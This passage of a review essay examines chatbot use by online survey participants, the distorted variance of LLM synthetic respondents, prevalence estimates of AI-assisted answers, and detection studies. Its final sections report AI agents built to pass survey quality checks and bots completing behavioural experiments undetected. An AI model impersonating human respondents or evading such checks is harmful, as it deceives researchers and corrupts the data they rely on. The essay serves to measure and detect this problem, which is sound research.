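| The writer's reasons as bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
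| The writer's full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

Chatbots changed how writers came across even when they only polished a finished paragraph, though much less than when they wrote one from scratch. Surprisingly, it barely helped when writers told the chatbot their reasons. All three chatbots generally shifted ratings in the same direction, so mixing answers from different ones would not cancel out the changes.

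Different tasks may explain why AI made people seem more extreme in Röttger's study but gave neutral, abstract answers in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's simulations. Röttger's chatbots argued for a particular person's position, while the simulated answers about social groups were not written for any participant. In both studies, AI removed some of the negative emotion.

Röttger's team compared the AI paragraphs with what people had written, not with what they really thought. A nervous writer may sound less certain than they are, so the AI version could be more accurate about confidence. That argument is less convincing for political extremity, because most participants did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. A participant's approval is also weak evidence that an answer is accurate. When Röttger and colleagues warned writers about this kind of distortion in a follow-up, the writers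 edited no more than before and liked the AI text just as much.

Another argument is that people increasingly think with AI in daily life, so researchers should study them as they are. *Who Answered This Survey?* predicts that the line between delegated and authentic answers "will blur until the distinction stops being useful". It compares this with earlier changes in polling, when researchers considered telephone interviews, and later online forms, a poor substitute for meeting people in person. The comparison is limited because a telephone doesn't suggest what to say. Even so, the essay prefers two or three words from the participant's own head to a polished paragraph from a chatbot.

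The main objection to assisted answers is the difficulty Xu and Malkin raise, that researchers can't tell an answer AI edited from one it invented. Copy-and-paste records provide a clue, since they can show that a participant copied their own draft into another program. A participant who copied the question may not have had a draft, but they could also have pasted in detailed notes of their own.

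Researchers would still have a problem even if they could reliably tell the two apart. Suppose a resident has no firm view about the empty lot, asks a chatbot, is convinced by the case for the garden and supports it from then on. The resident's answer is honest and is now their own opinion, but it is useless to a researcher who wanted to know what residents thought before they asked a chatbot.

It is becoming less clear what counts as an unaided answer. Xu and Malkin cite Yakura and colleagues' observation that people have become more likely to use words that LLMs favour, such as "delve". A participant may therefore sound like a chatbot without having used one, and researchers who discard answers for their vocabulary will discard some that people wrote themselves. But people can pick up these words without changing their opinions.

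Whether an assisted answer is acceptable depends on what the researcher is trying to find out:

| What the study is meant to measure | If AI polishes a finished answer | If AI supplies the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people prefer | Probably little harm | Misleading |
| Which reasons people think of by themselves | Little harm if AI adds none | Misleading |
| How strongly people feel | Distorted | Misleading |
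| How people naturally write | Misleading | Misleading |
| What people write with their usual tools | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The argument that a polished answer is still the person's own is strongest for the first two rows of the table, where content matters more than tone. It fails for the third row, because Röttger's results show that even a light rewrite can change how confident or angry someone seems. The objection that researchers can't tell polishing from invention matters most where the two columns differ. The distinction hardly matters for a study of natural writing, since either kind of help spoils the data.

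The argument for studying people as they are applies only to the last row. If residents normally use a chatbot when they write to the council, a study that bans chatbots will poorly represent the letters the council will receive. But people may use AI differently in a paid survey than they do elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers may check and edit AI text more carefully when more is at stake. Someone who lives next to the empty lot has much more reason to correct a chatbot that recommends a garden than someone earning $1.25 for a survey does.

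## Do models also narrow the answers to multiple-choice opinion questions?

Participants also use chatbots to answer fixed-choice questions, which produce most of the percentages that pollsters publish. A researcher can examine the text of an open-ended answer for signs of AI use, but a choice such as "somewhat agree" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made it.

There is little direct evidence on multiple-choice answers that participants select with an LLM's help. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, careless clicking could explain much of the difference between suspected LLM users and other participants. Most of the evidence on how models answer such questions comes from synthetic respondents, which researchers openly survey in place of people. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it urgent to learn how well models reproduce people's tastes, both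 because companies already sell synthetic panels and because LLM-written answers contaminate ordinary surveys.

Synthetic respondents are only indirect evidence about people who use AI, because a participant can read a chatbot's suggestion and choose a different answer. Researchers also usually give the model a persona, a short description such as "a 45-year-old Republican nurse from Ohio", while a participant who pastes in a question may say nothing about themselves. The results probably apply best to participants who submit the AI's answers without checking them.

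### The first silicon samples

The best-known early study, by Argyle and colleagues (2023), used GPT-3. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes its method. Argyle's team took data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. For each real participant, they wrote a first-person backstory that included the person's race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then did tasks from the survey as that person, such as predicting their vote for president.

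*AI-generated survey data*, an overview of such studies, reports that the simulated votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones, but that the method failed for independents. Most Republicans vote for the Republican, so a backstory that mentions the party is nearly enough to predict the vote. Independents disagree more with one another, and a backstory is much less help in predicting their votes.

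Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' opinions on topics from abortion to automation with those of 60 US demographic groups. Every group was more representative of the public than any of the models. Training on human feedback made the models less representative.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but the individual ratings varied less. The team also used each set of answers to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their opinions, such as how much warmer older people feel towards a group than younger people with the same politics. About 48% of the estimates from ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and some showed the opposite relationship. The same prompt also gave different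 results three months later.

### Pew's digital twins

These models are now old. In September 2026 Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published a test of whether AI-generated data from digital twins can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a digital twin as an LLM combined with detailed information about one real person so that it can imitate them. A persona describes only a type of person, so a twin should be more likely to reproduce the differences between, for example, two nurses of the same age and party.

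Pew built its twins from profile information and compared their answers with real public opinion. The questions covered timely subjects, factual knowledge and how certain respondents were, and the researchers also checked how much the results changed with the AI model. Pew's report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

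Pew Research Center considers asking real people a core principle of polling and would keep interviewing them even if AI became more accurate. But its results agree with the other research it summarizes, in which AI's estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understated disagreement.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has run several tests of how far models' answers differ from real ones. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that in 2025, models missed the real figures for approval of President Trump and for voting intention by between 4 and 23 percentage points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and on disapproval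 of Trump it reached 15 points for Black respondents.

Errors in a percentage don't show directly whether the answers were less varied. One question about screen time does. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* asked 1,000 people how often they intentionally unplug from all digital devices for at least an hour:

| Answer | People | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
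| Never | 16% | 0% |
| Rarely | 26% | 34% |
| A few times per month | 11% | 53% |
| A few times per week | 21% | 14% |
| Daily | 25% | 0% |

The synthetic column has no answers at either end of the scale, although 41% of people chose one of the ends. The loss can be measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If "never" counts as 1 and "daily" as 5, people's answers have a mean of 3.1 and a variance of 2.1. The synthetic answers have a mean of 2.8 but a variance of only 0.4, about four fifths lower. A typical question probably loses less, because this is one of Verasight's clearest examples and the company has a commercial interest in synthetic surveys doing badly.

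### Too alike and too different at once

It may seem odd that synthetic respondents both understate disagreement and exaggerate the differences between groups. The two errors fit together because variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

(If the groups differ in size, larger ones count for more in both parts.)

Suppose the town council asks 100 residents, half of them renters and half homeowners, whether the empty lot should become a garden. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Of the renters, 70% say yes, and of the homeowners, 30% do. On a yes/no question, the variance within a group is the share who say yes times the share who say no, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both groups. The groups' averages, 0.7 and 0.3, are each 0.2 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance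 is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

Here are the residents again, with two models that answer on their behalf:

| Who answers | Renters who say yes | Homeowners who say yes | Overall | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residents | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| A model that stereotypes | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A model that ignores the groups | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

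The stereotyping model's answers match the residents' overall percentage and total variance exactly, so a researcher who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong. But the difference between renters and homeowners accounts for 81% of the variance in the model's answers, compared with 16% among the residents. The model's answers include only two or three renters who oppose the garden, when 15 actually do.

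On a yes/no question, the overall percentage determines the total variance. So if a model gets the overall percentage right but reduces the variance within groups, the variance between groups must rise by the same amount. If the model instead pushes everyone in the same direction, as in the last row, the overall percentage is wrong. On questions with more options, answers can also gather in the middle of the scale, which reduces variety without changing the average much. This is roughly what happened with the question about unplugging.

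In real surveys, most of the disagreement is often between people in the same group. Among people under 30, 22% unplug every day, compared with only 27% of those aged 65 or over. If Verasight's four age groups were the same size, age would account for about 0.2% of the variance in who unplugs daily. Including someone's age in a persona therefore gives a model almost no information about their answer. To reproduce the real variety, the model would have to give different answers for people with identical descriptions.

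Li and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who found that models' answers differed substantially less between groups than people's did. Findings by Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, could reconcile these results. Ratto gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with those in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven subjects including health, crime and technology. The models understated the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, they erased differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

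Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average. The stereotyping model in the table shows how this can happen. It correctly has more renters than homeowners in favour, but it is 25 points off for each group, while guessing 50% for both would be 20 points off. The models in Ratto's study did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so answers from participants who use different chatbots won't always be wrong in the same direction.

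The last row of the table is probably more relevant to assisted answers. A chatbot that knows nothing about the person asking can't stereotype them, so it may well give renters and homeowners the same recommendation. An AI agent that fills in surveys under an invented identity is more like the stereotyping model.

Models can also reduce the variety in how opinions are combined, even when the percentages on each question are right. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes, on 52 questions. Opinions were linked substantially more tightly in the models' answers than in people's, by measures that included how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. Suppose two yes/no questions each split the public in half, and 40% of people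 answer yes to one and no to the other. If only 10% of synthetic respondents do so, most of the people with mixed views are missing, even though each question still splits evenly.

### Does a model choose the most common answer?

Li and colleagues propose an explanation for the lost variety. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 ANES. The first was about when the law should permit abortion, with four positions from "never" to "always", plus "other". The second was about what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants. Its options included making them all felons and sending them back, and letting them stay for a limited time under a guest worker programme.

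The researchers measured the probability that the models assigned to the answers instead of sampling replies. They found severe homogenisation, with too few minority opinions inside the simulated groups. They also tested what they call structural consistency, which means that a model is accurate both for broad groups and for the smaller groups within them. A model could, for example, correctly estimate that half of all men support a policy but miss that 80% of young men and 20% of older men do. The models had significant inconsistencies of this kind.

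One possible cause is that the training text misrepresents what the public thinks, because some people write more than others and some opinions spread further. Li and colleagues accept that this happens but suggest a second explanation, which they call the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis. If training rewards a model for matching the view of a person it has little information about, the model does best by always giving the most common answer.

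Suppose 60% of people hold view A and 40% hold view B, and a model answers A with probability q. Its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The chance of a match rises steadily with q, so the model does best by answering A every time, which makes it right 60% of the time. If it answered A only 60% of the time, in proportion to the real opinions, it would be right 52% of the time. The same holds for any number of options, because the chance of a match is the sum of each answer's share among people times the model's probability of giving it, and this sum can never exceed the share of the most popular answer.

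The hypothesis that models give each group's most common answer could explain why they exaggerate some group differences and erase others. If 70% of renters and 30% of homeowners want a garden, a model that always answers this way would say yes for every renter and no for every homeowner, turning a 40-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the figures were 70% and 55%, it would say yes for everyone and the gap would disappear.

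But the hypothesis doesn't fit pretraining, which would ideally teach a model to answer A 60% of the time if 60% of people choose A. It fits post-training better, since preference training can make the most likely answer even more likely. Santurkar's finding that human feedback made models less representative of public opinion is consistent with this.

The question about unplugging is harder to explain. Synthetic respondents most often chose "a few times per month", the least popular of the five answers among people. A model's estimate of which answer is most common could be wrong, and Li and colleagues allow that biased training text might cause this. The model could also tend towards moderate options. On contentious subjects, Li and colleagues also raise the possibility that chatbots' answers reflect developers training them to avoid inflammatory replies. A chatbot might then avoid an option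 such as making all unauthorised immigrants felons, however many people support it.

### Repeating a survey doesn't reveal the error

Researchers could detect unreliable synthetic answers by running the same survey more than once. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes how Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tried this with a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat. They ran it in three weekly waves, each with people from Prolific and synthetic respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. This produced 21 synthetic datasets and three human ones, with 11,648 observations and 123 variables in all.

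The team generated synthetic respondents in three ways and scored how consistently the results held up from wave to wave:

| Source of the answers | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| A single prompt that generates a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

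With the most elaborate method, synthetic samples reproduced their own results almost as well as human samples did. Results were most stable for demographics and broad preferences, and less stable for views of particular products and for relationships between variables. But agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency.

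A replication therefore can't confirm that synthetic answers are accurate. Combining several synthetic surveys may not help either. Averaging independent polls works because their errors partly cancel out, but synthetic estimates often draw on the same public text, the same demographic assumptions and sometimes earlier polls, so they are likely to share the same errors. The poll tracker 50+1 leaves them out of its averages for this reason. If pollsters in turn began to rely on synthetic data, polls and synthetic estimates would draw on each other, and the figures could stop reflecting actual opinion.

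### What synthetic respondents may be good for

Pollsters have a strong reason to look for alternatives to interviews. Only about 0.5% to 2% of the Americans they call or text complete the interview, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. Gallup has started to study whether digital twins could be useful, and other survey companies have launched similar projects.

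Supporters of synthetic respondents often make weaker claims than the ones critics attack. Some firms accept that they are selling a model, not a poll. One of their representatives, quoted in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, compares it to a saw that nobody should use as a hammer. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples but agrees that modelling is fine when the goal is prediction. Forecasters can predict an election without interviewing voters, and the vote count will show who was right, but it is harder to say what would prove a simulated opinion wrong if nobody asks the public.

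The most encouraging recent evidence comes from market research. PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive tested an AI method against 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people had rated their willingness to buy new personal-care products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the method reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. This is a much better result than Jahn's, but the task was easier. A company choosing among ten toothpastes mainly needs to know their order of popularity, and a model can get the order right even if its ratings vary too little. The study also compared the model with what people said they would buy, not with what they bought.

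Overall percentages on political questions can be fairly accurate too. Morris and Leff (2026) note in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that Verasight's first test came within four points on common political questions, although the errors for particular groups were larger. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic surveys with same-day polling averages in 14 Senate races in November 2026. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic surveys and 6.4 for the polling averages. With only 14 races, a few unusual results could account for much of the difference. Some of a synthetic survey's accuracy may also come from the polls it would replace.

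Another use is pretesting, where researchers try out a questionnaire before paying people to answer it. According to Storybench's *AI Can Fake the Crowd—But Not Replace It*, John Wihbey and Samantha D'Alonzo reviewed about 30 studies and found that models only loosely resemble real respondents but can help draft questions and run pilot tests. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests using simulations to revise the questions and decide whom to ask. Neither task requires the simulated percentages to be correct. However, a model may understand wording that tired participants would misread, so the pretest could miss a confusing question.

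Researchers can also combine the two kinds of respondent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) evaluates a method called rectification on a national diet survey and on Pew's American Trends Panel. A model predicts answers for a large group of people whose demographics are known and for a small group who have also answered the survey themselves. The small group shows how far off the predictions are. For an average, the simplest correction is

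estimate = average prediction for the large group + (average human answer − average prediction for the small group)

If the model predicts that 72% of the large group and 70% of the small group support a policy, but only 58% of the small group really do, the estimate is 72 + (58 − 70) = 60%. Including the prediction for the large group improves on the small survey alone because it adjusts for the slight difference between the two groups.

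The method depends on the variety that models tend to lose. If a model predicts a yes for every person in both groups, the estimate becomes 100 + (58 − 100) = 58%, the same as the human survey alone. Rectification also needs a set of answers known to be human, which a researcher doesn't have if participants secretly use chatbots.

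## How often do participants use AI?

Published estimates of how often online participants use AI range from about 1% to over 80%. They conflict less than they seem to, because researchers counted different things, studied different platforms and tasks, and detected AI use in different ways.

Suppose 100 people each take part in the same 50 studies, and 30 of them use a chatbot once, all in a study that required a long summary. Then 30% of the people have used AI and 30% of the answers in that study are assisted, but only 0.6% of all 5,000 submissions are assisted. A researcher deciding whether to trust a particular dataset needs its contamination rate, the share of that study's answers that are assisted or fully delegated. The share of people who have ever used AI is a poor guide to that rate.

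### The main estimates

The survey that Zulkey describes produced one of the best-known figures. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, report that 34% of participants had used LLMs to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Here it is next to the other main estimates:

| Study | Platform and date | What the researchers counted | Method | Estimate |
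|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, by 2024 | People who had ever used an LLM on open-ended questions | Self-report | 34% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | People who had ever used AI in a Prolific study | Self-report | 11.3% or 14.2% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it in a study | Chat histories | 68.4% |
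| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summaries in one study | Text classifier | 33% to 35% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, by 2025 | Participants in one pilot study who copied or pasted | Copy-paste records | 45% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, mid-2025 | Participants in three studies who submitted text they could not have typed | Keystrokes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, mid-2025 | Participants in one survey | Copy-paste records and self-report | 8% |
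| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | Participants in the same survey | Same | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | All submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Chat histories | 1.00% |

Much of this rate is due to the task. Veselovsky's team chose summarization because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM, so a third is probably close to the highest rate for any task on Prolific in 2023. Lin likewise considers text-rich tasks to be at the highest risk, and studies with supervision or identity checks to be at lower risk.

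The 45% from Rilla's pilot is an upper bound on AI use through copying and pasting. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the criteria for suspected LLM use, including those who admitted to it. To meet the copy-paste criteria, a participant had to copy at least ten words of the survey and paste in at least ten words from elsewhere, or paste something for every open-ended question. In their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added tests for bots, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Some may have given up on chatbots, while others may have switched to a method that leaves no such record, such as photographing the screen.

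Xu and Malkin's two figures come from small samples. The 8% on Prolific is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. In a longer version of the survey, the rate was 2%, or one person in 50. The 83.7% on Mechanical Turk is 41 people out of 49. That is too high to be due to chance, but it may not all be AI use. Many of these participants had closely related internet addresses, and some who said they had used an LLM may have been clicking at random. Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk, according to its own notice, so the highest figure in the table comes from a platform that researchers can no longer use.

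Self-reports and detection often identify different people. In Veselovsky's larger study, 31 of the 720 participants showed clear signs of LLM use, such as impossibly fast completion, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 participants admitted using an LLM but showed none of those signs. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted using one. Text-based methods also make errors, and Xu and Malkin cite two earlier estimates, of roughly 21% and 30%, that relied on the similarity between texts.

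### Direct evidence from chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues could look for AI use in participants' ChatGPT histories instead of inferring it from their answers. The histories came from Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chats to an earlier, unrelated study. In July and August 2026, the researchers invited 767 of these donors to upload their Prolific records as well, and 408 supplied usable ones. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

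Prolific's records show when a worker started and finished each study. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages the worker had sent in between, and found at least one in 1.76% of submissions. Some of these conversations were unrelated to the study, so the researchers had an LLM judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for. The LLM found that it had in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. One of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the LLM's judgement on 88.

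The 1% excludes participants' own answers that ChatGPT only polished. Including them would raise the figure to at most 1.76%, because the remaining submissions did not overlap with any ChatGPT message.

About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT in at least one study. They had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so if every submission had carried the same 1% chance of involving ChatGPT, practically all of them would have used it at some point. Nearly a third never did, because a few people account for most of the use.

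The 21 heaviest users made up 5% of the workers and accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Excluding them lowers the overall rate of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. This implies that they made about 12% of all submissions and used ChatGPT in roughly one in 18 of them. Only 13.5% of workers used ChatGPT for at least 2% of their submissions.

AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and among people who used ChatGPT more in daily life. It was no more common among people who completed many studies a day, which doesn't fit the idea that the main users are professional survey-takers trying to complete as many studies as possible. It also didn't increase detectably over more than three years, even though chatbots improved greatly.

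Participants used ChatGPT for more than essays and summaries. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% involved a fixed-form response, such as a choice, a rating or an exact number, and 57.5% involved a free-form response, with some involving both. In 55.1%, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective question, such as one about the participant's attitudes or preferences. So participants do ask chatbots which option to pick on opinion questions. They rarely use them for the whole study, though. Of the assisted submissions, 40% contained a single exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest, the time from the first message to the last was typically 29% of the time spent on the study.

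The rate in individual studies could differ from the 1% average. The 408 workers contributed an average of fewer than six submissions per study, too few to show how the rate varied between studies. Most studies could have had no assisted answers while a few had as large a share as Veselovsky's summaries. Sehgal and colleagues consider the two results compatible.

### Why do so few people report it?

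For the same project, 2,500 Prolific participants took a survey in July 2026. About 500 of them were asked directly, and 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The rest did a list experiment, in which no one has to say directly whether they used AI. Each participant reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some get a list that includes the statement about AI, and others get the same list without it. If the average count were 1.20 without the statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people would have counted it as true. The actual estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers, so embarrassment doesn't seem to have greatly lowered the direct figure.

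These results are hard to reconcile with the chat histories. In a follow-up survey, about 63% of participants said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those people had used it in a study, at least 43% of all participants would have done so, three times what the list experiment found.

Forgetfulness may be part of the explanation. A list experiment protects people who are reluctant to answer, but it doesn't detect AI use by someone who has forgotten asking ChatGPT one question two years and a thousand studies ago, or who doesn't think of that as help. The donors had also completed many studies, so they had more opportunities to use ChatGPT than newer participants.

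It's less clear why Zhang, Xu and Alvero got a much higher figure from self-reports on the same platform. They asked about open-ended questions, which should have lowered the figure if anything. But they promised participants that admitting to LLM use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. Their answer options also distinguished occasional from frequent use. According to Zulkey, about a quarter chose "sometimes" and fewer than 10% reported very frequent use. Someone who would answer no to a yes-or-no question might choose "sometimes".

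### How far to trust the 1%

The chat histories are the best available evidence on how much Prolific data is AI-assisted, but they cover only ChatGPT. Of the donors, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those conversations. The true rate for this group is therefore probably higher than 1%. But for it to reach the 9% that Asher's team found, other services would have to account for eight times as many assisted submissions as ChatGPT, even though the donors were chosen because they regularly use ChatGPT.

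Studying only weekly ChatGPT users, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. If other participants took part in studies equally often but never used ChatGPT in them, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be about 0.6%. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two biases is larger.

A bigger worry is that the workers were volunteers. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, only 767 completed it and donated their chat history. Someone who had pasted hundreds of survey questions into ChatGPT might well have decided against donating, and any conversations donors had deleted beforehand would presumably be missing. It is somewhat reassuring that donors gave their chat histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and that those who then refused to share the records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. But this comparison leaves out people who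 never donated a chat history, and it covers ChatGPT use in general, not in studies.

Finally, the data come only from Prolific, which checks identities and is among the better platforms for data quality. They don't cover Mechanical Turk or surveys that researchers advertise openly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, which describes how AI-generated responses affected one survey about foot care, lists warning signs such as near-identical email addresses and entries from outside the recruitment area. A platform that checks accounts would catch some of these before the survey began.

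### How many respondents are AI agents?

Interest in full delegation rose sharply in November 2025, when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported building an AI agent that passed standard survey quality checks. His result made it urgent to find out how many agents were already taking surveys.

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) collected 5,200 responses from ten platforms under 13 recruitment conditions. Their software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as possible AI agents, and no more than 1% on any other platform. They consider differences in the quality of human respondents a much more serious problem than AI agents.

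Even the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk may not have come from LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the team tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks that the flagged responses probably came from the simple scripts that have plagued online surveys for decades, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

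Prolific funded the study and developed the detection software. Two of the seven authors work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to collaborate, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers can't verify it because they don't have access to the software. Prolific's double-credit guarantee also gives it a reason to prefer a low count. Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, so studies that admit anyone might attract more agents.

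An independent comparison is therefore valuable. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, began by testing 211 people in person, where there was no doubt that they were human. They chose five detection tests that very few of these people failed and that commercial AI agents often failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one test:

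| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These percentages include people who failed as well as agents, and at low rates of AI use the people can easily outnumber the agents. If 1% of 1,000 respondents were agents and 2.4% of the humans failed a test, the researcher would flag ten agents and about 24 people. Online participants may also fail more often than people under supervision, for instance because they paste in text or look up answers. The failure rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate in person, and the samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

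Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source and that Prolific has few agents, if any. Their results for the rest of the market seem to differ. A failure rate of almost 20% is hard to attribute entirely to human error when only 2.4% of people failed in person, but Gordon's team found almost no agents outside Mechanical Turk. Careless or dishonest humans could account for much of the difference, since Zhang's tests might flag them while Gordon's software is designed specifically to detect agents.

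People have mistaken humans for bots before. In 2022 Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses they had collected on Mechanical Turk came from humans. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, and colleagues later investigated accounts with a history of bad data. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. When the team invited suspected bots to video interviews, real people appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, many had poor English and were taking surveys meant for Americans to make money.

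### Is it an existential threat?

Westwood describes LLMs as a "severe, potentially existential threat" to online survey research in his paper's abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and won one of the journal's annual prizes, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Westwood believes that the technology to verify human participation already exists and that only the will to use it is missing.

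In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues at Utrecht University extended the warning from surveys to experiments that measure reaction times. For *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, they gave 39 Prolific participants a classic attention test. People's reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and tend to resemble the times just before them. Several participants' times lacked one or more of these patterns and looked more like random numbers from a computer simulation, so the researchers suspected that these participants were bots.

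Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data and compared them with results from a similar task that people had done offline. He concluded that the suspicions were unfounded, because unusual reaction times don't imply a bot. He also argued that building a bot for one particular task would cost more than it could earn. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the Utrecht group agree that their markers were not enough to establish that bots were present. But they answer the argument about cost with videos of bots completing three typical experiments. These bots were made simply by giving instructions to an AI. The videos strengthen the evidence that such bots could take part in studies, though the group's evidence that bots had already done so no longer holds up.

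Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied with an audit of one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI use. In their title, they call contamination "real and substantial". Sehgal and colleagues report the audit's rate as 4.4%, more than four times their own estimate but about half of Asher's.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this literature conflates three things: people who use an LLM to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform without human involvement. Westwood's agent completed a survey, but to do the same on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would need an account with a credible history and would have to keep it while the company compared its behaviour across many studies. Litman, whose company also sells access to participants, considers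 this far harder than completing a survey from a link.

This is a strong argument against taking Westwood's demonstration as evidence that agents are common. It is less convincing against the claim that they could become common, because a verified human can open an account and then let an agent do the work. Westwood similarly worries about people selling accounts to overseas buyers with sophisticated tools.

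Rothschild and colleagues also criticize Westwood for not releasing the agent's code and for leaving the questionnaire, sampling method and analysis out of his audit with Frederick. Without these, nobody can check whether the 4.4% reflects AI use or a flaw in the method. The criticism is fair, though Westwood makes much the same one of Gordon's software, and there are obvious reasons not to publish a working survey bot.

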